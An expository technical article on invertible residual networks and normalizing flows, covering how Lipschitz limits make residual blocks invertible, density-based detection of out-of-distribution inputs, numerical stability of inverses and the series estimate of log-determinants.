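# Invertible Residual Networks, Density Estimation and the Detection of Unfamiliar Inputs

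## Using data density to know when a model should not be trusted

An invertible residual network is a neural network of the kind widely used to classify images, with a limit on the strength of each layer so that every output comes from exactly one input. The limit also makes it possible for the network to give a probability density for any image, as well as a label. *Invertible Residual Networks*, by Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, introduced the design in 2019. The density matters because of an older idea that a low value could serve as a warning that an input is unlike anything in the training data and that its label should not be trusted.

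Classifiers need such a warning because of the way they produce their answers. A classifier takes an input x and returns a probability p(y | x) for each label y on a fixed list. Most neural classifiers compute these probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw score o for each label and divides by the sum over all labels:

p(y = j | x) = exp(o_j) / Σ_i exp(o_i)

A classifier's class probabilities add up to one for every input. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls this a closed-world assumption, since the classifier treats each input as a member of one of the listed classes. A network for handwritten digits therefore returns ten probabilities for a picture of a shoe, and none of them stands for "not a digit".

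Most experiments on the problem use the same few collections of small images. MNIST holds handwritten digits and FashionMNIST holds pictures of clothing. Both have greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 holds photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, horses and trucks, and SVHN holds photographs of house numbers. Both have images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. CelebA holds photographs of celebrity faces. Researchers train a model on one collection, treat its held-out test images as in-distribution, and use another collection as out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

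Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and recorded its confidence, meaning the largest of its ten class probabilities, which would be 0.1 if all ten were equal. Average confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10's test images. It was 0.800 on SVHN, where none of the ten labels can be right, and 0.825 on smoothed random noise.

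They also proved that confidence can get arbitrarily close to one in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and on each region its raw scores are linear functions plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by ever larger factors, it eventually stays inside one region. Every raw score then changes linearly with the factor, so the label with the largest slope gains a growing lead over the others and its softmax probability tends to one. The proof needs the mild condition that no two labels have identical slopes in that region. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor that took random noise to 99.9% confidence was about 8.

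Real images cannot grow like that, because pixel values have a maximum. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues more generally that low-dimensional pictures of overconfidence are a poor guide to how deep networks behave on images. The SVHN measurement is therefore better evidence than the theorem, and it shows a less serious problem. Average confidence dropped on the house numbers, so it carries some information about unfamiliarity, but a mean of 0.8 is still high for images with no correct label.

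Low confidence can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself. A scrawled digit may lie halfway between a 4 and a 9, in which case probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are correct and more training data would not sharpen them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, as with the shoe, and more data could remove it. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) built a test that distinguishes the two in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They trained on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary MNIST digits with digits that have several plausible labels, and used FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar data. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, explains that the ambiguous digits come from a generative model that interpolates between its internal codes for two digits.

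Mukhoti and colleagues compared two scores, the entropy of the softmax output and a density computed on the network's internal features. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two labels share it equally. It separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but was unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. The density separated digits from clothing but gave overlapping values to clear and ambiguous digits. A density therefore complements p(y | x) but cannot replace it.

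### Bishop's proposal and its premises

The density idea goes back at least to the early 1990s. In work on fault monitoring, Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, recommended building an input density model alongside a classifier, because the training data might not cover every kind of fault. Later work most often cites Bishop's version (1994), from *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop was concerned that industry could not be sure a trained network's outputs would remain reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error and demonstrated a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines.

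One way to decide when not to trust a classifier is to fit a density p(x) to its training inputs and refuse to predict for any x whose density falls below a chosen threshold. As Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues restate the reasoning in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), the classifier probably had too few examples in such a region to make a reliable decision there.

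Bishop also had a statistical justification, which Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, set out in terms of two hypotheses. Either x came from the training distribution, with density p(x), or it came from some distribution of novel inputs, with density n(x). If α is the share of novel inputs one expects beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(novel | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) p(x) / (α n(x)))

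Nobody knows n(x), because novel inputs are the ones nobody anticipated. Bishop assumed it was constant, meaning that novel inputs are spread evenly over a wide region. The probability of novelty then depends on x only through p(x), so setting a threshold on p(x) is equivalent to setting one on the probability of novelty. With α = 0.01 and n = 0.001, for example, an input of density 0.1 has about one chance in 10,000 of being novel, while an input of density 0.000001 has a 91% chance. Under these assumptions the rule is optimal. But a constant n(x) is a strong assumption, since photographs of house numbers, for instance, occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible 32 × 32 colour images rather than being spread evenly over it.

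Taken out of the oil pipeline, the proposal is an argument from low density to untrustworthy prediction, and it needs three premises:

1. Density measures familiarity. Where p(x) is low, the training data hold little that resembles x, and where it is high they hold a good deal.
2. Familiar inputs have high density, so that a threshold can let them through and stop the rest.
3. The fitted density is right away from the data, in regions where unfamiliar inputs fall and where no training example was available to correct the fit.

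This argument was plausible in Bishop's setting. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) reports that he fitted a model to four classes, with 16 numbers describing each input, and that it detected data from a fifth. Morningstar and colleagues suspect that this success was a coincidence or was partly due to the low dimension. With images, however, Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 itself. At least one of the argument's premises must therefore be false for those models, but the finding alone does not show which.

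### Density, likelihood and two scores

A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume. If a length is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1 metres, its density there is 10 per metre, because the total probability, 10 × 0.1, must be 1. The probability that it falls in a given stretch 0.01 metres wide within that range is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one. Its value also depends on the units, since 10 per metre is the same as 0.1 per centimetre.

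The density that a fitted model gives to an input is the input's likelihood under that model. Researchers nearly always work with its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is 2.3 for a density of 10 and −2.3 for a density of 0.1. Logarithms turn the product of many densities into a sum, and maximum likelihood training maximizes this sum. For example, bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 could be fitted to three measurements, 1, 2 and 3. A curve centred at 0 gives the data a total log-likelihood of −9.76, and one centred at 2 gives −3.76. No other centre gives a higher total than 2, so the curve centred at 2 is the maximum likelihood fit.

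For a large enough sample, maximising the average log-likelihood is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model, a standard measure of how badly the model fits. But the training objective depends on the model's density only at the training examples. Elsewhere, the only general constraint is that the density must integrate to one over the whole space. How a model distributes the remaining probability depends on its architecture and the details of training, so the premise about regions away from the data needs separate evidence.

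Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but a density is defined over continuous values. A flexible model could therefore increase the likelihood without bound by placing ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers. To prevent this, Nalisnick and colleagues follow the usual practice of adding a little random noise to every training image, which brings the density closer to a probability for the original whole-number image.

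Researchers usually score image models in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) / d for an input of d values. A lower score means a higher likelihood. A model that spreads its density evenly over the 256 brightness levels gives each value a density of 1/256 per level, so it scores 8. The flow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.464 on the CIFAR-10 test images. Dividing by d makes large differences in likelihood look small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension corresponds to a factor of about 10⁹² in density.

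The usual measure of a warning score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution one. Under Bishop's rule, the OOD score is the negative log-likelihood. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

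Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier used low confidence as its warning score and reached an AUROC of 0.850 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. But the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78.3% of SVHN images. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when the threshold a user would want performs badly.

### Densities from invertible maps

Applying Bishop's rule to images requires a density for images. The simplest estimate, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes among methods for rejecting novel inputs, counts the training examples near x. This works well in two or three dimensions. Literal counting fails for CIFAR-10 because cutting each of the 3,072 axes in half already produces more than 10⁹⁰⁰ cells, almost all of them empty.

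A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that maps each input x to a latent vector z = f(x) with the same number of values. It is chosen so that the latent vectors of the training data look like draws from a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of this base distribution is known exactly, and we can convert it into a density for x by accounting for how f stretches and squeezes space.

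One dimension is enough to see how. Let u be a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, with density 1, and let x = 2u. The stretch of u from 0.3 to 0.4 holds a probability of 0.1. Doubling carries it to the stretch of x from 0.6 to 0.8, which must hold the same 0.1 in twice the width, so the density of x there is 0.5. Stretching an interval by 2 halves the density. For a general smooth map the same bookkeeping applies to very short intervals: the probability p(x) dx on one side must equal q(z) dz on the other, where q is the base density. Dividing by dx gives

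p(x) = q(f(x)) · |f′(x)|

In the example f(x) = x/2, its derivative is 1/2, and the formula gives 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 as before.

In d dimensions the Jacobian matrix J(x) takes the place of the derivative. It is a d × d table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f multiplies a small volume around x. A map that doubles lengths along one axis and triples them along another, for instance, multiplies areas by 6. In logarithms, the change-of-variables formula is

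log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The first term is high when the latent vector lands where the Gaussian is dense, and the second, the log-determinant, is high when f expands the neighbourhood of x. Either term can therefore give an input a high likelihood. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, point out that invertible maps can be chained freely. The determinants of successive layers multiply, so their logarithms add, and a deep flow needs only one log-determinant from each layer. The model generates a new image by drawing a latent vector from the Gaussian and running the layers backwards.

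### Coupling flows and the residual alternative

Computing the determinant takes the most work. The standard method, elimination, works through the matrix column by column. For each of the d columns, it adjusts up to d rows, each with up to d entries, so the work grows as d³. For CIFAR-10, that is about 29 billion steps for one layer and one image, and training would have to repeat them for every image in every pass.

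If the matrix is triangular, with only zeros on one side of its diagonal, the determinant is simply the product of the d diagonal entries. Coupling flows, among them the widely used Real NVP and Glow, have this form by design. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, a and b. It copies b unchanged, and it rescales and shifts a by amounts that two neural networks, s and t, compute from b:

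new a = exp(s(b)) · a + t(b), new b = b

If a = 3, b = 1, s(1) = ln 2 and t(1) = 5, the layer outputs 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 for the first part and 1 for the second. We can invert the layer by reading b = 1 from the output, computing s and t again, and solving for a = (11 − 5)/2 = 3. The networks s and t never have to be inverted, so they can be arbitrarily complicated. The new b does not depend on a, so the Jacobian has a zero in the lower left corner. Its diagonal entries are 2 and 1, so the determinant is 2 and the log-determinant is s(b), or the sum of its components when a has several. Because each layer leaves part of its input unchanged, a flow rearranges or mixes the values between layers so that all of them are eventually transformed.

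In principle, flows with triangular Jacobians can represent any well-behaved density that is positive everywhere, as Papamakarios and colleagues show by construction. They write p(x) as a product of conditional densities, one for each coordinate given the coordinates before it, and then replace each coordinate with the conditional probability of a value at or below it. This map has a triangular Jacobian whose determinant is exactly p(x), and it spreads the data evenly over a unit cube. A second map of the same kind can turn this uniform distribution into any other base distribution. However, a single coupling layer is much less flexible than the map in this proof, so practical flows have to stack many of them.

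Behrmann and colleagues had other objections to coupling layers. The choice of how to split the input matters, and these designs involve many other choices that nobody understands well. They also differ from the architectures that classify best, and Behrmann and colleagues suggested starting from those instead. They chose the residual network, a stack of blocks that each output x + g(x), where x is the block's input and g is a small network that computes a correction to it. If the same architecture could also supply a density, one design would provide both quantities that Bishop's rule needs, the label probabilities and p(x).

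Unlike a coupling layer, an ordinary residual block x + g(x) may not be invertible. If g(x) = −x, for example, the block maps every input to zero. Its log-determinant is also harder to compute, because every output value may depend on every input value, so the Jacobian lacks the zeros that simplify the calculation for a coupling layer. Behrmann and colleagues made the blocks invertible by requiring each g to be a contraction, a function that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor, and they estimated the log-determinant instead of computing it exactly.

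## How a limit on each residual block makes the network invertible

Inverting a residual block y = x + g(x) is awkward because the correction g(x) depends on the very x that one wants to recover. Behrmann and colleagues express their limit on g as a condition on its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ means ordinary length. The function 0.5 tanh(x), for example, has L = 0.5, because tanh is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1. Requiring g to be a contraction means requiring L to be below 1, and every y then comes from exactly one x.

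### From a contraction to an inverse

Rewriting the equation as x = y − g(x) shows that its solution is a fixed point of the map T(x) = y − g(x), meaning a value that T leaves unchanged. Since y is constant, T shrinks the distance between any two points by the same factor as g.

Two different solutions cannot exist. If x and x′ both gave y, subtracting one equation from the other would give x − x′ = g(x′) − g(x), and therefore ‖x − x′‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖. Since L is below 1, this is possible only if ‖x − x′‖ = 0, so x = x′.

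A solution always exists, and the proof also provides a way to compute it. Start from any guess x₀ and apply T again and again:

x_{k+1} = y − g(x_k)

Each step is at most L times as long as the one before. If the first step has length s, the steps that remain after the nth add up to at most Lⁿs + Lⁿ⁺¹s + … = Lⁿs/(1 − L). This bound tends to zero, so the sequence converges, and because g is continuous, the limit satisfies x = y − g(x). This argument is known as the Banach fixed-point theorem. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), which applies it to the attention layers of language models, notes that it works with any p-norm, not just ordinary length. To invert a whole network, one inverts its last block first and works backwards.

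The sum of the remaining steps also gives a bound on the error after n iterations:

‖x − x_n‖ ≤ Lⁿ/(1 − L) · ‖x₁ − x₀‖

If g(x) = 0.5 tanh(x) and y = 1, the equation to solve is x + 0.5 tanh(x) = 1. Starting from 1, the iteration gives 0.619, 0.725, 0.690 and 0.701, which alternate around the solution, 0.698. After four steps, the bound allows an error of up to 0.5⁴/0.5 × 0.381, or about 0.048, while the actual error is 0.003. The bound is loose because it uses g's steepest slope. Near the solution the slope is only about 0.32, so each step cuts the error to roughly a third.

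The inverse takes longer to compute when L is larger. Guaranteeing an error below a thousandth of the first step takes 11 iterations at L = 0.5 and 88 at L = 0.9. The bound does not depend on the number of input values, so at the same L, a photograph needs no more iterations than a single number for this guarantee. On CIFAR-10, Behrmann and colleagues needed between 5 and 20 iterations for reconstructions without visible errors. Each iteration takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once, and reconstructing a batch of 100 images took between 0.15 and 0.75 seconds.

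The same limit controls how much a block F(x) = x + g(x) can distort distances. The difference between two outputs is the difference between the inputs plus a change in g that is at most L times as long. This change can point along the input difference or against it, so

(1 − L) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖x − x′‖

The forward map therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L, and the inverse has one of at most 1/(1 − L). At L = 0.5, the block can stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5, and its inverse by at most 2. At L = 0.9, the bound for the inverse rises to 10.

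Contraction is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary. *Invertible Monotone Operators for Normalizing Flows* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example g(x) = 5x. The block outputs 6x, so dividing by 6 inverts it, but the fixed-point iteration would diverge because each step multiplies the error by 5. A coupling layer that copies b and adds t(b) to a is also a residual block, and it is invertible no matter how steep t is. Ahn and colleagues use a weaker condition, strong monotonicity, which in one dimension means that the slope of the whole block is always at least some positive number η. Every block with a contractive g meets this condition with η = 1 − L, and the block that outputs 6x meets it with η = 6.

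### Keeping every layer within the limit

Computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network exactly is NP-hard, so in practice designers work with an upper bound. In the image models of Behrmann and colleagues, g consists of three convolutional layers with a nonlinearity φ between them:

g(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x))

The stretch factor of a composition of functions is at most the product of their individual stretch factors. Common nonlinearities such as ReLU, tanh and ELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) never have a slope above 1, so only the linear layers in g can increase distances. A linear layer W can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of its spectral norm, its largest singular value. If the spectral norms of all three linear layers are below 1, g is a contraction.

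Power iteration estimates the spectral norm. It takes a random vector, applies W and then the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The direction that W stretches most gradually takes over, and the amount by which W lengthens the current vector is the estimate σ̃. A convolutional layer would fill an enormous matrix if someone wrote it out, but power iteration only has to run the layer and its transpose. After each estimate, Behrmann and colleagues rescale the layer:

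W̃ = c W/σ̃ if σ̃ > c, and W̃ = W otherwise

Here c is a coefficient below 1 that the designer chooses. With one power iteration per layer, the step increased the time for a training pass on 128 images from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

Power iteration never overestimates the spectral norm, because no vector of length 1 can grow by more than that norm. Suppose W multiplies one coordinate by 3 and another by 1, giving it a spectral norm of 3. Starting from a vector with equal coordinates, power iteration gives 2.236, then 2.984, then 2.9998. If training used the first value with c = 0.9, the rescaled layer would have a spectral norm of 0.9 × 3/2.236 = 1.21, and invertibility would no longer be guaranteed. Using the second value would give 0.905, which is safe. Because the estimate can be too low, the finished network has to be checked. Behrmann and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 networks with c =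 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, using a slower method that obtains all singular values of a convolution from its Fourier transform. Every layer had a spectral norm below 1 and close to c. In ordinary residual networks, about two thirds of the layers had spectral norms well above 1.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, point out that the Fourier calculation is exact only if a filter that runs off one edge of the image re-enters at the opposite edge, whereas most convolutional networks pad the edges with a constant. They also found that power iteration is very slow when the two largest singular values are close, and in their test it had not converged after 2,000 iterations. Their alternative replaces the matrix G by GᵀG at each step and takes a suitable root of the Frobenius norm, which is the square root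 of the sum of squared entries. For the matrix with stretch factors 3 and 1, this gives 3.162, 3.009 and 3.00006. The values approach the spectral norm from above, so each one is a valid upper limit, subject to the same assumption about edges.

Another option is to accept a looser bound. Nützel, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters*, use contractive residual blocks to rearrange the internal codes of a pretrained image compressor before a generator learns from them. They rescale each weight to a fixed norm, so a closed formula gives a bound that holds at every training step without power iteration or a later check. The bound allows their map to stretch distances by up to 65%, but at eight test points they found no direction stretched by more than 6%.

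The original design also has this slack, because c limits each layer rather than the whole block. With three layers, c = 0.9 guarantees L ≤ 0.9³ = 0.729, and c = 0.5 guarantees L ≤ 0.125. A block with c = 0.5 can therefore change distances by at most an eighth, which is much stricter than a limit of 0.5 on the whole block. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that when no layer can lengthen a gradient, a chain of layers tends to shrink it, which makes the network less expressive than its nominal limit allows. Changing the nonlinearity may help. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) cites an earlier proof that norm-limited layers can approximate every single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if they use GroupSort, a nonlinearity that sorts its inputs within groups.

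### What a block cannot do and what a stack can

In one dimension, a block has slope 1 + g′(x). The limit keeps g′(x) strictly between −1 and 1, so the block's slope lies strictly between 0 and 2. A single block therefore cannot map x to −x, 2x or 3x, which require slopes of −1, 2 and 3.

Depth removes the upper limit on the slope, because the slopes of successive blocks multiply. As Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) note in *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks*, two blocks with g(x) = (√2 − 1)x each multiply their input by 1.414 and together double it. Two blocks with a slope of 1.732 triple it. A hundredfold stretch takes at least seven blocks, because each block's slope is below 2 and 2⁶ is only 64. *LiD-GLM* (2026) contains a short proof that a stack of any depth is still the identity plus a correction with a finite Lipschitz constant, though that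 constant need not be below 1.

A one-dimensional network of these blocks cannot compute x → −x at any depth. If a < b at the input of a block, the output for a is still below the output for b, because g changes the gap between them by less than the gap itself. Every block therefore preserves order, whereas x → −x reverses it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training five linear blocks to negate numbers between −10 and 10. The mean squared error stayed at 33.39, about the same as always answering 0, and the network learned to multiply its input by a small positive number.

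With one extra coordinate, set to zero at the input, the same five blocks learned the task with an error below 10⁻¹⁰. The extra coordinate makes rotation possible, and a half-turn takes (x, 0) to (−x, 0). Five turns of 36° make a half-turn, and each moves a point by 0.62 times its distance from the centre, which is within the limit.

Invertible residual networks still cannot represent a reflection, whatever the number of dimensions. Suppose each point moves in a straight line from x to x + g(x). After a fraction s of the way, it is at x + s·g(x). Because s·g is also a contraction, two points never meet on the way. A map that keeps a dividing surface fixed and carries points from one side to the other would force such a meeting, and Zhang and colleagues used this argument to rule out all such maps. They also showed that doubling the number of coordinates by adding zeros removes the restriction.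 For an invertible map with Lipschitz constant k, about k + 4 blocks are then enough. One block writes the required displacement into the extra coordinates, most of the others move the point in equal steps, and the last resets the extra coordinates to zero.

Adding zeros to the input is less useful for a density model. The zeros confine the data to a slice of the larger space that has no volume, where the density can grow without bound, so one would have to fill the extra coordinates with random noise instead. A density model also has less need than a classifier to reflect its input. It only has to map the data distribution onto a Gaussian, which is its own mirror image, so it loses little if it cannot reflect.

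Density estimation therefore depends on which distributions a stack of blocks can produce. Earlier theory had given only negative answers, but *Universal Approximation of Residual Flows in Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2021) proved a positive one. It assumes that each g may be any function with L ≤ 1/2 and measures the mismatch between two distributions by the squared distance between their average features. Under its stronger assumptions, each added block can remove a fixed share of the remaining mismatch, so the number of blocks needed to reduce the mismatch to a fraction δ grows only like log(1/δ). The result is weaker than the title suggests, because the proof uses a finite list of features, and two different distributions can have the same averages for all of them. It does not show that the density is right at any particular point, least of all far from the data.

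Ahn and colleagues tried to loosen the limit on the single block. They take an ordinary contractive G and define the output y implicitly through x − y = G(x + y). If G has Lipschitz constant L, the slope of this map can reach (1 + L)/(1 − L). At L = 0.9 this is 19, compared with 1.9 for an ordinary block. Their flows fitted MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sets of small ImageNet photographs better than comparable flows, but running the network forwards now requires iteration, as inverting it does.

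### The cost in classification accuracy

Behrmann and colleagues measured what the limit costs a classifier. They trained the same architecture with and without it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes. The test errors, in per cent, were:

| | No limit | c = 0.9 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.69 | 6.78 | 6.93 | 8.71 |
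| CIFAR-100 | 23.97 | 24.58 | 25.99 | 29.45 |

At c = 0.9, the limit leads to nine extra mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, too few to distinguish from chance. At c = 0.5, accuracy clearly falls on all three collections, though the drop is modest for a network whose blocks can each change distances by only an eighth.

The table shows only the effect of the limit. Other changes that invertibility requires also reduce accuracy, since a standard residual network of similar size, ResNet-164, had an error rate of only 5.50% on CIFAR-10. For example, an invertible network cannot add dimensions to its representation between layers, so Behrmann and colleagues added 13 channels of zeros to the three colour channels of each image. Without them, accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The last stage of the network is not invertible, because it averages the features over the image and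 passes 256 numbers to a linear classifier, and the image cannot be recovered from those numbers.

Behrmann and colleagues also turned the coupling flow Glow into a classifier, and two versions of it had error rates of 12.63% and 12.36% on CIFAR-10. An i-ResNet with about the same number of layers and channels had an error rate of 8.03%, and it trained with a standard optimizer at a learning rate at which Glow diverged. They took this as a sign that residual blocks suit classification better. But i-RevNet, a classifier built from coupling layers that preserve volume, reached 5.6% in their own test, so coupling layers do not in themselves prevent accurate classification. The results support a narrower conclusion that Glow, a design tuned for density estimation, classifies poorly, and that an i-ResNet can do both tasks without losing as much accuracy.

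To test invertibility, the researchers ran 100 fixed-point iterations per block on the features of trained networks. This recovered the original CIFAR-10 images from the i-ResNets, but the images it produced from ordinary residual networks bore no resemblance to the originals. On MNIST, ordinary networks reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, although their training did not require it. The CIFAR-10 failures do not strictly prove that those networks have no inverse, since the iteration also fails on the invertible function 6x, but they do show that one cannot count on recovering the input without the limit.

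### Invertible on paper and invertible in a computer

The argument above assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds every number, and the inverse may magnify the rounding error. If the forward pass is off by a small vector δ, the reconstruction can be off by up to Lip(F⁻¹) · ‖δ‖, where Lip(F⁻¹) is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse, plus any error from computing the inverse. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when Lip(F⁻¹) is very large.

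They give the example of a coupling layer that multiplies one value by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. This is trivial to invert in exact arithmetic. But after eight such layers, two inputs that were 1 apart give outputs 10⁻⁸ apart, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near those outputs. The computer may therefore store both outputs as the same number, and then no inverse can recover both inputs.

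Whether a layer and its inverse have global Lipschitz bounds depends on the type of layer. A coupling layer that only adds t(b) to a has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + Lip(t) in both directions. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues proved that no global bound exists for coupling layers that also rescale a, as those in Real NVP and Glow do. The scale depends on b and multiplies a, so a small change in b has an effect that grows with the size of a. For a contractive residual block, the bound 1/(1 − L) on the inverse holds for all inputs. These bounds multiply across blocks and become very large in deep networks, so they are more useful for choosing an architecture than for predicting the error in practice.

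Maximum likelihood training discourages the network from almost collapsing any direction of its input, because the objective includes the log-determinant of the Jacobian. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's singular values, so it falls steeply as any of them approaches zero. This penalty applies only at the training examples, so the network may still almost collapse some directions at unfamiliar inputs.

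Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues tested this with a published Glow model and a published Residual Flow, the density model built from i-ResNet blocks, both trained on CIFAR-10. They mapped images to latent vectors and back and measured the reconstruction error, using 10,000 images from each unfamiliar collection. These collections included SVHN, random noise, photographs of textures and places, and the varied objects in tinyImageNet.

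| Images | Glow, share with infinite error | Glow, mean error on the rest | Residual Flow, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Texture | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| tinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0.017 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | – | 0.0072 |

The Residual Flow never failed, and its error stayed at about the same level for every kind of input. Glow failed on a quarter or more of the images in three of the photograph collections and on all of the noise. However, Glow was more precise on CIFAR-10, where the Residual Flow's error was several hundred times as large. Stopping the Residual Flow's inverse after finitely many iterations also adds some error.

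Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues conclude that Glow's likelihoods on such inputs may be meaningless, because the change-of-variables formula requires an invertible map. That may be too strong, since computing a likelihood takes only the forward pass. A failed reconstruction is a reason to distrust the likelihood, but it does not measure the likelihood's error. The SVHN row matters more for using density as a warning, because Glow inverted these images of house numbers as accurately as it inverted CIFAR-10. Exploding inverses therefore cannot explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN higher likelihoods, and a stable architecture probably would not fix the problem.

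Classifiers are more prone to unstable inverses than density models, because ordinary classification training does nothing to keep the inverse stable. When Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues trained a Glow-like network with rescaling layers only to classify CIFAR-10, it reached 89.07% accuracy, but its smallest singular value was about 2 × 10⁻¹² and its reconstruction error was infinite. Adding the flow's log-likelihood to the training objective with a very small weight reduced the error to 0.0013, with accuracy at 89.71%. Directly penalizing stretching in both the forward and inverse directions worked equally well.

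Newer flows have had the same problem. *FALCON* (2025) describes a flow whose training loss encourages invertibility but does not guarantee it, and its reconstruction errors were around 10⁻². A second network, trained to reverse the first, reduced them to about 10⁻⁴, so the flow's output still contained information that its own inverse failed to recover. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) reports that a flow with an exact inverse in theory could lose invertibility in practice, and that its developers restored it by adding noise to the data early in training and using 64-bit arithmetic afterwards.

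In experiments by Nützel and colleagues, how much a map stretched its inputs mattered more than the type of layer it used. Their contractive residual map recovered its inputs with an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁶. An invertible coupling map without limits stretched some directions by a factor of more than 360 and nearly flattened others, and the generator trained on its output produced poor chest X-rays. Additive and rescaling coupling layers did about as well as the residual blocks once they limited the norms of the networks inside those layers, although each of these comparisons used a single training run of the generator.

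## How the likelihood of a residual flow is computed

A flow's log-likelihood is the log-density of the latent vector plus the log-determinants of all its layers' Jacobians. An invertible residual network computes the latent vector in one forward pass, but the log-determinants are harder to compute. A block x + g(x) has the Jacobian I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of g. For a CIFAR-10 image, J has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Behrmann and colleagues replaced the log-determinant with an infinite series and estimated its terms with random vectors, without constructing J. They had to cut the series off after a few terms, and the resulting error was the i-ResNet's main weakness as a density model.

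### The log-determinant as a series of traces

In one dimension, the block has slope 1 + a, where a = g′(x) lies strictly between −1 and 1. The logarithm of the slope then has a standard series:

ln(1 + a) = a − a²/2 + a³/3 − a⁴/4 + …

In d dimensions, the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of J take the place of a. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged, and a d × d matrix has d of them if we count repeated and complex ones. The eigenvalues of I + J are 1 + λ₁, …, 1 + λ_d, and their product is the determinant. Its logarithm is therefore the sum of all the ln(1 + λᵢ), each of which has the series above. The sum of the k-th powers of the eigenvalues equals the trace of Jᵏ, meaning the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Adding the d series term by term gives

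ln det(I + J) = tr(J) − tr(J²)/2 + tr(J³)/3 − …

The series converges because g is a contraction, meaning that its Lipschitz constant L is below 1. J therefore cannot lengthen any vector by more than a factor of L, so its eigenvalues have magnitude at most L. The trace of Jᵏ then has magnitude at most dLᵏ, which shrinks geometrically as k grows. The determinant is also positive because g is a contraction, so the formula needs no absolute value. If g(x) = 5x, the function x + g(x) is still invertible, but g is not a contraction. The series is then 5 − 12.5 + 41.7 − …, which diverges even though the true value is ln 6, or about 1.79.

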